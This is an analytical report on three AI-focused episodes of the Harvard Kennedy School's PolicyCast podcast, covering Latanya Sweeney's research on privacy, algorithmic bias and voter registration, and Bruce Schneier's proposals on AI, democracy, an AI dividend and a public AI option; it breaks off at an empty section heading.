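# Artificial intelligence on PolicyCast, the Harvard Kennedy School podcast

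## What PolicyCast is and which episodes are about AI

PolicyCast is the interview podcast of the Harvard Kennedy School, a graduate school of public policy and government. In each episode, a host talks with one or two guests for roughly half an hour to an hour about a public problem and what governments could do about it. Most guests are on the School's faculty. Topics have included methane, Arctic diplomacy, college admissions, and why African teams have not done better at the World Cup.

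Three known episodes deal mainly with artificial intelligence (AI), computer systems that do things people associate with human thought, such as recognizing a face or answering a question. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney was the guest in September 2021, and the security technologist Bruce Schneier was the guest in September 2023. The political theorist Danielle Allen and Mark Fagan, who teaches the management of public services, appeared together in March 2025.

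### The show and its hosts

The podcast goes back at least to late 2014, when the Harvard Gazette, the University's news site, ran a notice of "this week's episode" on how people abroad saw the grand jury decision in Ferguson, Missouri, where a police officer had shot a Black teenager. PolicyCast was weekly then, and its episodes were probably shorter than they later became. A listener reviewing the show on Chartable, a podcast directory, praised its "short bite sized episodes" and its host, identified only as Matt.

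By July 2020 the host was Thoko Moyo, the School's associate dean of communications, and Ralph Ranalli and Susan Hughes produced the show, according to the credits of Harvard Kennedy School's *Championing human rights amid disease and discrimination*. Ranalli, a former journalist and public television producer who worked in the School's communications office, had become the host by January 2022. In his last seasons as host, he produced and edited the show himself.

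Those seasons ended on 17 July 2025 with episode 286, *Forget smaller or bigger. If you want better government, invest*. At the end, Ranalli said it was "the last HKS PolicyCast episode for the time being" and his final one as host. He gave no reason and no date for a return.

Public listings show no newer episodes. In May 2026 the show's own page at Harvard Kennedy School still had no. 286 as the latest episode, above an invitation to explore the archive "from the past decade". In August 2026 the newest guests listed on Pod Engine, a site that tracks podcasts, were from spring and summer 2025. The show has paused, and Ranalli's phrase allows for a revival. There is no sign that it has formally ended or moved to another name, but it has released nothing for more than a year and has no new host, so it may well have ended.

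The pause matters more for AI than for most of the show's subjects. The most recent of the three AI interviews came out in March 2025, so none of them covers later systems, laws or accidents.

### How an episode runs

The last episode is typical of the format. It opens with a line about "research-based policy solutions," followed by a clip from later in the conversation of the guest, the behavioral scientist Elizabeth Linos. Ranalli then gives a spoken introduction that repeats much of the written summary on the episode's page. The interview lasts about 45 minutes, and near the end Linos is asked for practical advice on where a state or local official should start.

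Linos mainly argues that people who want a small government and people who want a large one both need a government that works. Like most PolicyCast guests, she draws on her own research. She describes a randomized trial with emergency dispatchers in nine American cities, who for six weeks shared advice with colleagues and received another dispatcher's story once a week. Burnout was lower six months later, and resignations fell by more than half. Listeners get a clear account of what the researcher did and found, but no second expert is there to ask how well the result would hold elsewhere. Linos herself says later that nobody knows whether what worked in Chicago will work in Fort Worth.

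The host works for the School, most of the guests are its scholars, and the tone is friendly. At one point Ranalli remarks that Linos's account "just seems to make so much sense". The host asks informed questions that often draw out a useful qualification, but seldom presses guests as a hostile reviewer would. The podcast has won a silver award from the Council for Advancement and Support of Education, an association for people who work in university communications and fundraising. The Council praised the show as intelligent, timely and easy to understand. That praise is fair, but it is about how well the show communicates, and judging a guest's argument requires looking at the research behind it.

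The School publishes a summary, notes on the guests, production credits and a transcript with the audio. It has also reused interviews as articles. For example, it published edited excerpts from a conversation with the political scientist Graham Allison on its website later in the year the episode was broadcast.

By 2025, episode pages for Harvard Kennedy School's *PolicyCast* usually included a list headed "Policy Recommendations". Of the ten most recent episodes in one directory's listing, nine have such a list, and the exception is a commencement special with the television journalist Christiane Amanpour. The lists are the most quotable part of the page, but they condense what the guests said. Linos's has four items, all about trying a procedure oneself and fixing small obstacles in it. In the interview she added that the same exercise may expose the need for structural change, and that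 governments can work on both at once. The list omits this, so a reader who saw only the list would think her a more modest reformer than she is. For the AI episodes too, the transcript is the better guide to what a guest proposed and how firmly.

### The three AI episodes

A few terms come up in all three conversations or in the debates around them. An algorithm is a series of steps that turns an input into a result. For example, a program might use a defendant's record to score the risk that the person will flee before trial. Many algorithms now are made through machine learning, in which a program works out its own rules from a large set of examples, called training data. A program trained on records of unfair decisions may make similarly unfair ones. Generative AI produces text, images or other content after training on large amounts of human work; ChatGPT is the best-known example. Frontier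 AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the phrase referred to different systems in 2023 and 2025.

Most of the AI discussed here was in daily use well before the public began to talk about it. Harvard Kennedy School's *Experts discuss how to harness AI* gives examples that include web advertisements matched to the reader, the voice assistants Siri and Alexa, chatbots that help people through a bureaucracy, and software that suggests bail amounts. This report therefore includes any episode whose main subject is AI or automated decision-making, even if nobody in it mentions a chatbot. Three known episodes meet that test.

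| No. | Date | Length | Guests and their posts at the time | Main claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 | 17 September 2021 | 31:54 | Latanya Sweeney, professor of the practice of government and technology at the Kennedy School | Automated systems can treat some groups worse than others and erode privacy, so society needs technology that people build or examine for the public's benefit |
| 255 | 20 September 2023 | 43:53 | Bruce Schneier, lecturer in public policy at the Kennedy School and chief of security architecture at the company Inrupt | AI could change democracy for better or worse, and regulation and other tools must make it work for citizens and not only for large technology companies |
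| 278 | 12 March 2025 | about 41 minutes | Danielle Allen, professor at the Kennedy School and founder of the Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation; Mark Fagan, lecturer in public policy at the School and faculty chair for public service delivery in its executive education program | AI can help governments serve citizens better if officials test it, deploy it with care and regulate it |

ChatGPT launched in late 2022, between the first two episodes. Sweeney spoke more than a year before the launch, when public argument about AI was mostly about scoring, ranking, advertising and surveillance. The Schneier episode, which Harvard Kennedy School published as *AI can be democracy's ally*, came ten months after the launch and takes the new tools as its starting point. By the time of the third episode, *AI can make governing better instead of worse*, public agencies were already using those tools,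 sometimes badly.

Few PolicyCast episodes are about AI. Of the fifty episodes numbered from 237 (May 2022) to 286 (July 2025), two are mainly about it. The proportion was about the same when generative AI was newest. Of the 24 episodes from October 2022 to April 2024 that Chartable summarizes, one, Schneier's, is about AI, while five are about climate change or the move away from fossil fuels. PolicyCast was never a technology program, and its three AI episodes, recorded about eighteen months to two years apart with guests from different specialties, are best read as separate interviews rather than as a series or a planned debate.

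There may be a fourth episode about AI. The numbering reaches 286, but the feed of Harvard Kennedy School's *PolicyCast* holds only 220 episodes, so at least 66 numbers have no recording in it. The podcast released many short interviews when it was weekly, and one on robots or facial recognition could easily be among those missing from the feed.

### Episodes that come close

No. 217 is the most likely to be mistaken for an AI episode, because the research library Policy Commons has filed it under "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "algorithms", although its summary never mentions AI. *Championing human rights amid disease and discrimination* (Moyo, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) is a 35-minute conversation with the philosopher Mathias Risse and the human rights lawyer Jacqueline Bhabha, both of the School's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy. It came out on 1 July 2020, in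 the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, and is about emergency power. Governments were restricting movement, closing borders and increasing surveillance. Risse and Bhabha accepted that some of this might be necessary for a while to save lives, but argued that safeguards had to keep the measures from eroding human rights in the long run. The discussion of surveillance and Risse's research, which includes technology and human rights, probably explain the labels.

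In episode 232, from January 2022, Ranalli and Allison discuss the rivalry between the United States and China. The summary lists AI, quantum computing and green energy among the technologies in which China is catching up or already leads. Overall, the conversation is about economic strength, military power and Taiwan.

Two other episodes deal with subjects where automated systems are common, though neither summary presents AI as the topic. In no. 242 (October 2022), Danny Schneider, a co-founder of the Shift Project, discusses its data on the schedules and working conditions of hourly service workers. Software often draws up these workers' schedules. In no. 252 (April 2023), Stephen Goldsmith, a professor at the School, argues for fitting roads, bridges and pipes with sensors that can warn of faults before they become expensive to repair.

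The Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, comes up in two of the 2025 episodes. According to the summary of the Allen and Fagan interview, it was speeding up the government's use of AI while disclosing almost nothing about the tools. The Linos interview covers its offer to pay federal employees to resign. About 75,000 accepted, which Linos considers no different from a normal year's turnover.

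### Other Harvard podcasts on AI

Some people appear on more than one Harvard podcast, so it is easy to credit PolicyCast with a remark someone made elsewhere. This confusion is most likely with Schneier, who also appeared on Terms of Engagement, a live show from the Kennedy School's Ash Center for Democratic Governance and Innovation. Its hosts are Stephen Richer and Archon Fung, who has been a PolicyCast guest more than once. The topics of Schneier's episode, *An Optimistic Take on AI and Democracy*, include ways of regulating AI and proposals for the government to take a direct ownership stake in the most powerful technology firms. The episode followed the publication of *Rewiring Democracy*, his book with Nathan Sanders, and so reflects later thinking than his 2023 PolicyCast interview.

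Goldsmith, the advocate of sensors, has his own podcast, the Data-Smart City Pod. Its 77th episode, Data-Smart City Solutions' *The Complicated Interplay*, covers how governments could use generative AI and what operating standards they would need, a subject close to Allen and Fagan's. The guest is Dan Huttenlocher, the first dean of the computing college at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

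Justice Matters comes from Harvard Kennedy School's Carr Center, now the Carr-Ryan Center. In the episode *Human Rights in the Face of Emerging Technology*, the lawyer Vivek Krishnamurthy discusses what AI and other new technologies mean for the human rights movement.

Harvard Thinking is a University-wide podcast. Its AI episode, Harvard Gazette's *Is AI friend or foe?* (2024), brought together a lawyer, a computer scientist and a statistician. None of the three PolicyCast episodes has a panel like this. One of the speakers, Sheila Jasanoff, teaches at the Kennedy School. After decades of studying risk, she was struck by "how inexplicit this idea of threat is" when people warn about AI.

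## Latanya Sweeney on biased algorithms and lost privacy, 2021

Sweeney's interview opened "Systems Failure", a fall 2021 PolicyCast series about economic, technological and other systems that treat people unequally and can deepen inequality. Harvard Kennedy School (2021) introduced her as a pioneer of data privacy and of research on algorithmic bias, in which an automated system systematically treats some groups worse or differently. She had been chief technology officer of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, and had recently founded the Public Interest Tech Lab at Harvard.

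Sweeney argues that engineers decide how a product works and everyone else then lives by those decisions, although no legislature voted on them. One of her examples is the mobile phone, which keeps broadcasting an identifying number so that it can join familiar Wi-Fi networks without delay. Stores can use the signal to locate the phone and follow its owner from the shelves to the cash register. While Sweeney was at the FTC, officials were asking whether shoppers should have to opt in to such tracking or be able to opt out. Her team looked at how phones work and found other solutions, such as having the phone change its number from time to time, which Apple's phones now do.

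Sweeney tells the rest of the story through three of her own experiments, first on privacy, then on fairness and, in 2016, on elections. She concludes that "every democratic value" is now "up for grabs", depending on what technology design allows. Three examples cannot support so broad a claim, and the three systems failed in different ways. Only the system in the fairness experiment learned from data, so only that case is about AI in the usual sense.

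### Names for anonymous records

For her privacy work, Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for $20, as she recounts in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000). The list gave each voter's name, address, ZIP code, birth date and gender. Hospital records circulating at the time left out names but often included ZIP code, birth date and gender, so anyone with both files could look for matches.

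A match would often point to one person because there were far more possible combinations of ZIP code, birth date and gender than voters. Cambridge had five ZIP codes, and the list recorded two genders and about a century of birth dates, which makes 365,000 combinations for 54,805 voters. Using summaries of the 1990 census, Sweeney estimated that the combination was probably unique for 216 million of 248 million Americans, or 87%. According to *How unique am I?* from AboutMyInfo, a project she leads, her earliest success was finding the medical information of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts.

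The famous 87% figure may be too high. Golle, in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, used the 2000 census and got 63%. Sweeney's team ran a more direct test on the Personal Genome Project, whose volunteers make their DNA and health data public. Schneier, who was a PolicyCast guest ten years later, described the result in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013). Of 579 volunteers who had given all three facts, the team named 241, or 42%, and the project confirmed that up to 97% of the names were right.

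The Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* objected that no expert would call such records de-identified, because a full birth date, a ZIP code and a gender reveal too much. That is a fair defense of careful methods, but Illinois was distributing hospital data with exactly those fields when Sweeney wrote her paper, so her warning applied to agencies' actual practice.

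### The arrest advertisements

A web search for Sweeney's name brought up an advertisement reading "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?" The advertiser, Instant Checkmate, sold public records and had no arrest record for her. In *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013), Sweeney examined whether such advertisements followed a racial pattern.

She started with 63 first names, nearly all from earlier research on names that American parents gave mostly to Black babies or mostly to white ones. She then searched the web for real people with those names and collected 2,184 full names. Among the photographs she could find, 88% of those for "Black-identifying" names showed Black people, and 96% of those for "white-identifying" names showed white people. In September and October 2012 she searched for every full name once on Google and once on the Reuters news site, where Google also placed advertisements.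 She cleared the browser's memory each time so that earlier searches would not affect the next one.

The searches produced 5,337 advertisements. Most were for public records, but among the four largest sellers only Instant Checkmate used the word "arrest".

| Site | Type of name | Names searched | Instant Checkmate ads | Ads suggesting an arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | Black-identifying | 835 | 488 | 291 (60%) |
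| Reuters | White-identifying | 1,349 | 638 | 308 (48%) |
| Google | Black-identifying | 835 | 366 | 335 (92%) |
| Google | White-identifying | 1,349 | 66 | 53 (80%) |

On Reuters, an Instant Checkmate advertisement was about 24% more likely to suggest an arrest if the name was Black-identifying. (The paper's figure of 25% comes from rounded percentages.) A gap this large would occur by chance alone less than once in a thousand times.

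Those percentages don't show a bigger difference on Google, where Instant Checkmate seldom ran ads at all on searches for white-identifying names. About 40 arrest ads appeared per hundred Black-identifying names searched, compared with 4 per hundred white-identifying names. Some of that difference may come from the sample, because Sweeney deliberately collected extra white-identifying names, many belonging to people with a large online presence.

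In the interview, Sweeney says the advertisements claimed that people had arrest records. Most only suggested this, and so did nearly half of the ads for white-identifying names on Reuters. Some names were exceptions to the pattern, such as Dustin, a white-identifying name that drew arrest wording 81% of the time on Reuters, and Imani, a Black-identifying name that drew it only 25% of the time.

Sweeney could not tell what caused the gap. Instant Checkmate might have supplied more arrest wording for Black-identifying names, but its representatives told her that it gave Google the same texts for groups of last names, not first names. Readers' clicks are another possible cause. An advertiser could give Google several versions of an advertisement, and Google's system would show them equally often at first, then favor whichever drew the most clicks. If readers clicked on "Arrested?" more often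 beside a Black-identifying name, the system would start showing it there more often, even if nobody at either company intended that. The way Google stored advertisements for fast delivery might also have contributed, or all of these factors might have combined.

Ranalli asks how racism gets into code. The clicking explanation would be a very good answer, but it remains a hypothesis because only the companies had the records that could test it.

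Sweeney is much more confident about the law in the interview than in the paper. She tells Ranalli that the advertisements violated the Civil Rights Act. The paper discusses Title VII of that Act, which covers employment, and concludes that it would not apply unless a person had an arrest record and could prove that an employer had used the advertisement or the company's information. The paper also borrows a test from employment law, which treats a practice as suspect when one group's rate of good outcomes is less than 80% of another's. The ratio for neutral advertisements on Reuters was 77%, which would be suspect "if this were employment".

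Other parts of the Act cover settings such as hotels, restaurants and federally funded programs, but none generally bans discriminatory advertising. An advertiser could also argue that the Constitution protects commercial speech, although that defense is weaker if the advertisement is misleading. Sweeney's claim of a clear violation therefore goes too far. The advertisements could still harm someone looking for a job or an apartment, and existing law gave that person little help.

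### Faces and language models

Ranalli also credits Sweeney with showing that facial recognition works badly on darker skin. Sweeney replies that the finding came from Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published it in *Gender Shades* (2018), after running 1,270 photographs of politicians through three commercial programs that guess a person's gender. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of the darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men.

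Guessing gender is a different task from recognizing an individual, which is what police and border officers need. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 recognition programs in 2019 and found that many, when comparing two photographs, were 10 to 100 times more likely to mistake two different people for the same person if the faces were Asian or African American than if they were white. Some of the most accurate programs had much smaller gaps between groups, so the problem is partly due to program quality, and buyers can avoid the worst of it.

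Language models have a less visible form of bias. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025), Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues adapted psychological tests of hidden prejudice for eight models trained to avoid openly biased answers. The models still made stereotyped associations, including one between race and crime. Sweeney had studied advertisements with a similar pattern more than a decade earlier.

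### Changing a voter's address

The election experiment followed reports from Riverside County, California, where Republicans arrived to vote in a 2016 primary and found that someone had changed their party registration. In *Voter Identity Theft*, Sweeney, Yoo and Zang examined official websites across the country to see whether this could happen elsewhere. In 35 states and the District of Columbia, an impostor could buy the personal details needed to submit a change to someone else's registration. A false change of address could leave a voter at the wrong polling place with only a provisional ballot, which officials set aside until they have checked whether the person may vote.

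Sweeney's spoken figures make the danger sound somewhat greater than the published ones do. She says $9,000 would be enough to take a few percentage points off the vote in each of "over 35 states". The paper estimates that changing 1% of registrations on all 36 websites would cost $10,081 to $24,926, and that changing 5% would cost roughly $30,000 to $54,000. These estimates assume the attacker has to buy the data; one who already had it would pay much less. Even at the higher prices, such an attack would be cheap for a foreign government or a well-funded campaign. Sweeney also says provisional ballots do not count in most states. According to the paper, officials counted 62% of them in full in 2016, although 24 states rejected those cast in the wrong precinct.

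It is less clear that the attack would have worked. The researchers submitted no false changes, so they did not test what happened after a request arrived. In CyberScoop's *Election officials criticize Harvard study of voter registration vulnerabilities*, officials from Indiana and Colorado replied that an election worker reviewed every change and that their states mailed a notice to the new address. Colorado's system had once cut off an election official within minutes for looking up too many voters. The officials also said that nobody had ever carried out such an attack, but one had happened in Riverside County, at least on a small scale. Sweeney acknowledged at the time that most states had procedures that could detect or limit an attack. In the interview she says only that most of the states are still vulnerable.

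### Better design and public tools

Sweeney's general answer is public interest technology, meaning technology that people build for a public purpose, or examine and change to serve the public. Her experiments are of the second kind. She also wants companies to examine and change their own products before selling them. In her courses, she teaches a method for this that she calls stakeholder design, in which a company considers the people a product will affect, looks for ways it might harm them and adjusts it.

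She would like companies to back the result with something like a warranty, such as a guarantee that a product is free of a particular privacy problem. The idea is attractive because it replaces a vague promise with a specific one, but she does not explain who would check the guarantee or what customers would get if it proved false. Checking guarantees and compensating customers would probably require law, and she suggests that regulation might take the form of such a warranty.

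Two projects from her Lab show what she has in mind. VoteFlare monitors a voter's registration or mail-in ballot and sends an alert if anything changes, much as credit monitoring does for a bank customer. It went live in December 2020, as Axios reported in *New tool watches for voter purges ahead of Georgia runoffs* (2020). MyDataCan lets people use apps as usual while saving a copy of their data in a private store they control. They can then see what data the apps have about them and reuse it elsewhere.

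### Why she trusts markets more than laws

Sweeney puts "economic alternatives" first among the ways to make large technology companies change. She argues that governments are slow to deal with problems that build up gradually, such as climate change, and that technology moves too fast to wait for a perfect law. She also sees demand growing. Her students in their twenties find some technology creepy, whereas people a decade or two earlier mostly enjoyed the novelty. Apple already advertises its privacy protections. She still wants people to fight for better policy, but expects the largest change to come when customers are "voting with their wallets".

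Public pressure can work. In *Preparing the Next Steps and the Next Generation*, Walsh describes a student at Sweeney's Data Privacy Lab who showed Facebook Messenger users how precisely others could track them. More than 85,000 people downloaded his tool, and Facebook soon changed the app. Embarrassment prompted the change, though, since users had no need to buy anything else.

Sweeney's evidence is the best case against relying on the market. She and her 13-year-old son counted more than 100 organizations that could know he had visited a single website. He had been unaware of this, and people cannot punish companies they have never heard of. The person whose name appeared beside "Arrested?" was not a customer of Google or Instant Checkmate in that transaction, and both companies stood to gain from the click. Voters cannot take their registration to a competing state. Sweeney also says that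 the big technology companies are now the only ones "really in control", which makes it hard to see where strong alternatives would come from. Two years later, Schneier asked for a new government agency instead.

MyDataCan has not put that kind of pressure on anyone. In the interview, about a year after its release, Sweeney said it had "a lot of traction". Its app page, which has a copyright notice running to 2025, features four apps: VoteFlare, an archive of internal Facebook documents, an exercise program for people at Harvard and a service for sending proverbs to friends. The system stores data only from participating apps, and although users receive a copy of their data, companies can still keep their own.

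VoteFlare has done better. It was still running before the 2024 election, when its project manager, Josh Visnaw, discussed it in Marketplace's *VoteFlare's mission to upgrade voter communication* (2024). The Public Interest Tech Lab (2025) promoted it again the following April, along with new research that gives voters a different reason to use it. Ohio removed 109,119 registrations from its rolls in the 90 days before the 2024 election, when federal law forbids systematic removals. In *A Systematic Review of the 109,119 Voter Registration Drops in Ohio*, Sweeney found a lawful explanation for 87% of them and none for the other 14,539. The secretary of state's office dismissed the study but did not explain those removals, according to a news report reprinted in the Ohio Chamber of Commerce's *Before 2024 election* (2025).

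It is uncertain how much alerts help. In 2021 Sweeney called VoteFlare "very effective" because users had written that it eased their anxiety. A later experiment measured behavior, but it tested a single text message to inactive voters, not VoteFlare. In *Efficacy of Text Messaging in Activating Hard-to-Reach Voters*, Sweeney and Visnaw found that 5% of the Ohio voters who received the message updated their registration, compared with 4% of those who did not receive it. In Rhode Island the figures were at least 10% and 9%. A gain of one percentage point is worth the price of a text message, but VoteFlare is free to voters, and the Lab's 2025 announcement included an appeal for funding.

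## Bruce Schneier on AI, democracy and corporate control, 2023

Schneier shares Sweeney's complaint that a few companies design technology that everyone else has to live with, but he expects little from customers. He wants a government or non-profit body to run an AI, and a new federal agency to regulate other AI. Harvard Kennedy School (2023) lists both proposals at the top of the episode page. He takes longer to reach them in the interview because he spends much of it on uses of AI that did not exist in 2023 and may never exist.

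### From explaining politics to taking part in it

He begins with propaganda. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency in St. Petersburg employed hundreds of people full-time to manipulate American opinion. AI would let far smaller groups do the same, so Schneier expected more governments and more Americans to try it in the 2024 elections. A year after those elections he was less worried. In *How AI Could Drive the 2026 Midterm Elections*, Sanders and Schneier (2025) call the earlier fear "rather quaint" because the president was by then posting AI-generated images of himself as pope.

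Schneier thinks the larger change will come in small steps. A chatbot that can explain physics from a textbook could also explain a politician's positions to a voter. One that knows the voter's views could recommend a candidate in a school board election the voter has ignored, or write a comment on a bill for the voter to send. Eventually an AI might submit comments of its own. Schneier is sure that some agency has already received such a comment without knowing it. He expects society to cross a line when people know that an opinion comes from an AI and still take it seriously.

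When Ranalli asks what the benefit would be, Schneier answers that the AI might do a better job. That is a good reason to read an AI's argument. But officials also learn from public comments how many people care about a question and how strongly, which they can't learn from a comment with no person behind it.

Ranalli takes the idea from Schneier on Security's *Six Ways That AI Could Change Politics*, an article that Schneier wrote with the data scientist Nathan Sanders in the summer of 2023. It proposes six milestones:

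1. A legislature or agency accepts testimony or a comment that an AI wrote and that carries the AI's own name.
2. A legislature adopts the first original amendment written by an AI.
3. Campaign messages from an AI do better in poll tests than those from consultants.
4. An AI creates a political party with its own platform, and human candidates win elections under its banner.
5. An AI earns money by itself and gives it to campaigns.
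6. An AI brings about the same policy in several jurisdictions at once.

Schneier and Sanders wanted milestones that would matter, could plausibly happen soon and would be visible. They left out an AI swinging an election because nobody could separate its effect from everything else that influences voters. They admit that some of the six milestones they chose would be almost as hard to detect. A consultant who loses to an AI has no reason to announce it, and lobbyists often bury small amendments among many others, so the second milestone could pass unnoticed.

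The fourth would be hard to miss. In 2022 a Danish artists' collective built a chatbot to lead a "Synthetic Party", which failed to collect enough signatures to get on the ballot. A Japanese party led by a human has since done much better, as Schneier recounted in his 2026 interview with the Ash Center. Takahiro Anno, a software engineer, came fifth among more than fifty candidates for governor of Tokyo in 2024, using an AI that answered voters' questions around the clock. He won a seat in the upper house of parliament the next year, and his party, Team Mirai, now has 11 seats in the lower house. In WPSU's *How AI is changing democracy*, Sanders explains that the party's chatbot interviews voters and turns their suggestions into proposed edits to the platform, which Anno accepts or rejects.

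### Traffic lights and taxes

Schneier would happily let an AI time traffic lights, read chest X-rays or pick places to drill for oil if it did these things better than people. He is more cautious about letting it decide tax policy, foreign policy or the right level of unemployment, because the answers depend on what people value.

The line is not entirely clear, because someone still has to decide whether traffic lights should favor drivers or pedestrians, and how many false alarms to accept for each additional cancer found early. The main difference is that people argue less about these choices, so it is easier to settle them once and leave the rest to a machine.

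Schneier does not think that values rule AI out either. He knows little about taxes and already votes for people who share his idea of a good society, trusting them to work out the details. An AI with his values could be a similar proxy. He would find out whether it had them the way he learns a friend's values, by asking and then watching what it does over time. He concedes that these words describe AI poorly, since an AI only imitates having values. Another weakness of the comparison is that a company can replace the model behind an assistant with a single update, while a friend's character seldom changes so suddenly.

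By the time of the WPSU interview, Schneier had a more practical rule, at least for government benefits. An AI could approve easy disability claims but never refuse one, leaving the harder cases to staff. Its mistakes would cost the government some money but wouldn't deprive any deserving person of a benefit. Officials could widen its powers if it did well. This rule is a better guide than the distinction between technical and political tasks because it depends on who an error would hurt.

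### A service that acts like a friend

Schneier's main objection to present AI is that for-profit companies build, train and control it. His argument depends on the difference between trusting a friend, who delivers a package because of a personal relationship, and trusting FedEx, which does it under a contract and probably more reliably. People already confuse these two kinds of trust when a company has a mascot or a funny Twitter account, and he expects them to do so far more when its product talks to them in a human voice and remembers what they like.

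Such an assistant could be what Schneier calls a "double agent", which does things for its user but not necessarily in the user's interest. If it recommends an island, a hotel and an airline, the user can't tell whether it has learned the user's tastes or whether the hotel chain paid. This matters more for more serious subjects, and he doubts that Amazon's AI would give a straight answer about labor unions.

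All of these cases are hypothetical. Schneier infers the danger from how Google and Facebook already make money, which he describes as spying on people and selling advertisers the chance to manipulate them. The inference is reasonable, but a law requiring companies to disclose paid recommendations would address the hotel case, and he does not discuss one. The case of Amazon and the unions is harder because it involves no payment, and a slant could enter during training without leaving anything to disclose.

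By 2026 Schneier had a real example of an operator's influence, although the pressure came from a state. He told the Ash Center that the online version of the Chinese model DeepSeek would not discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, but a copy downloaded to a laptop would. He concluded that much of the control lies in the "harness", the ordinary software that a company wraps around a model.

### Could personal AIs replace representatives?

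Schneier's most ambitious idea in the episode concerns legislatures. Voters have complicated opinions, and a law can take millions of forms, but voters can choose from only two or three candidates. He compares this to a restaurant menu, which exists because diners can't all negotiate with the chef. He imagines every citizen's AI bargaining with everyone else's until they reach the compromise "that is best for the community". He calls this science fiction, though not the stupid kind, and says he has no idea whether it would work.

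He has since put it more bluntly. "AI can eliminate the need for politicians," he wrote in a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *Will A.I. Be a Creator or a Destroyer of Worlds?*

Schneier is right that an election is a very coarse signal of what voters want. But representatives do more than stand in for citizens who are too numerous and too far apart to meet. They also hear evidence and change their minds, trade one aim for another, and face voters when a law turns out badly. *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an excerpt from his and Sanders's book *Rewiring Democracy*, acknowledges the need for bargaining and would have the proxies do it. Someone must still write the rules by which millions of proxies reach agreement, including how to weigh a mild preference of many people against a strong need of a few, and that person would have more power than any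 senator. And if the result is a disaster, each citizen can correct only their own proxy and has nobody to vote out.

Chris Beem, a political theorist and a host of the WPSU program, raised a related objection after Schneier and Sanders had left. He said that every citizen holds "a little sliver of sovereignty" and that no tool can take over the responsibility that comes with it.

Schneier accepts a good deal of this. In an essay for the Swiss magazine Schweizer Monat, he grants that letting AI vote would raise participation but leave people further from understanding politics. The book excerpt says that people form their preferences by learning and arguing, rather than already having them for a machine to find. If so, the menu is a poor comparison. A diner usually knows what sounds good, but many voters only find out what they think about a pension reform after others have attacked and defended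 it. The excerpt leaves open a smaller role for AI in helping people deliberate and find common ground, which is much easier to defend than the legislature of proxies.

### The AI dividend

Ranalli also asks about payment for the human writing that AI companies train on. Schneier's plan combines automatic licensing, as in American music, with equal payments, as in Alaska. The music licensing body ASCAP collects royalties automatically, so a radio station can play a song without asking the songwriter. Alaska gives every resident a yearly check from the state's oil revenue.

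Raghavan and Schneier (2023) had already proposed, in *Artificial Intelligence Can’t Work Without Our Data*, that large companies pay $0.001 for each word their AI produces, with similar fees for images. They estimated that each American would get a couple of hundred dollars a year. In return, companies would get a license to train on public data. Everyone would receive the same amount, because paying people by the word would encourage them to publish drivel.

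At that rate, a $200 check for every resident requires 200,000 generated words per person per year, or about 550 a day. For some 335 million people, that comes to 67 trillion words and $67 billion. Few Americans read that much chatbot text in 2023, so the estimate must have depended on image fees and on companies building AI into their other products.

The fee looks heavier now that AI does long jobs unattended. A million words would cost $1,000. Raghavan and Schneier's *The AI Dividend* (2023), which outlines the policy more fully, charges for words when a model first produces them, whether or not anyone reads them. The threshold for paying is only $10 million in yearly revenue, so many firms outside Big Tech would also have to pay.

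A blogger who respects Schneier but hates the plan wrote a post, also called *The AI Dividend*, objecting that the plan leaves out people abroad whose writing the companies used. Under the proposal, other countries can charge their own fees, but this helps people only where a government does so.

In the interview, Schneier worries that chatbots are eating their own "seed corn". People used to write web pages on how to change a tire on a particular car, and advertising paid them for the visits. If drivers ask a chatbot trained on those pages, the visits stop, and nobody writes the page for next year's car. Training on AI output instead makes the models worse, he says. The dividend's bigger gap is that it does nothing about this, because the person who writes about tires gets the same check as a neighbor who writes nothing. Royalties based on use, as in music, would give the writer a reason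 to continue, but Raghavan and Schneier say that even the companies can't tell whose words shaped an answer.

Politicians have since proposed several versions of the idea. Alex Bores of New York proposes his own "AI Dividend" in *AI Is Moving Fast*, also arguing that AI companies built their wealth from the public's data. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the largest AI companies, a stake that LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* values at an estimated $7 trillion. Schneier told the Ash Center that he dislikes public ownership of this kind and prefers Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposal to tax AI companies' energy use or output, which is close to the fee he proposed in 2023. He cited Norway's energy industry as a warning about public ownership, which is an odd example because state oil revenue has given Norway one of the largest public investment funds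 in the world.

### An AI public option

Schneier's first recommendation is what he calls an AI public option, an AI that a government or non-profit runs to the public's specifications as a counterweight to corporate AIs. Asked for precedents, he names nuclear research, which the government took over because it was too dangerous for companies, and medical research, which it funds because companies neglect unprofitable drugs. The medical precedent is better because nuclear laboratories worked in secret, and he wants a public AI to be more transparent than Google's.

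A government would control its AI, as companies control theirs. A ruling party could bias its answers on taxes or immigration, and a citizen whose AI represented them in Congress would have as much to fear from the government as from Amazon. Schneier does not address this objection in the episode. His best defense is that he wants public AI to exist alongside corporate AI, so that no single owner's bias goes unchallenged, and that a non-profit could run it.

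A group of Swiss universities has since shown that a language model can be built with public money, releasing Apertus in 2025. Speaking to the Ash Center, Schneier praised the model for avoiding illegally taken copyrighted material and badly paid labor, and for running on hydropower in an existing data center. He estimated that it was about a year behind the best models, which its makers were not trying to match. University control also keeps the government at some distance from the model.

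However, Apertus is a foundation for others to build on, so his point about harnesses applies to it too. A company could wrap a public model in software that favors its advertisers, which would make the assistant a double agent again. To give people an assistant they can trust, a public body would also have to run the finished service.

### A regulator for AI

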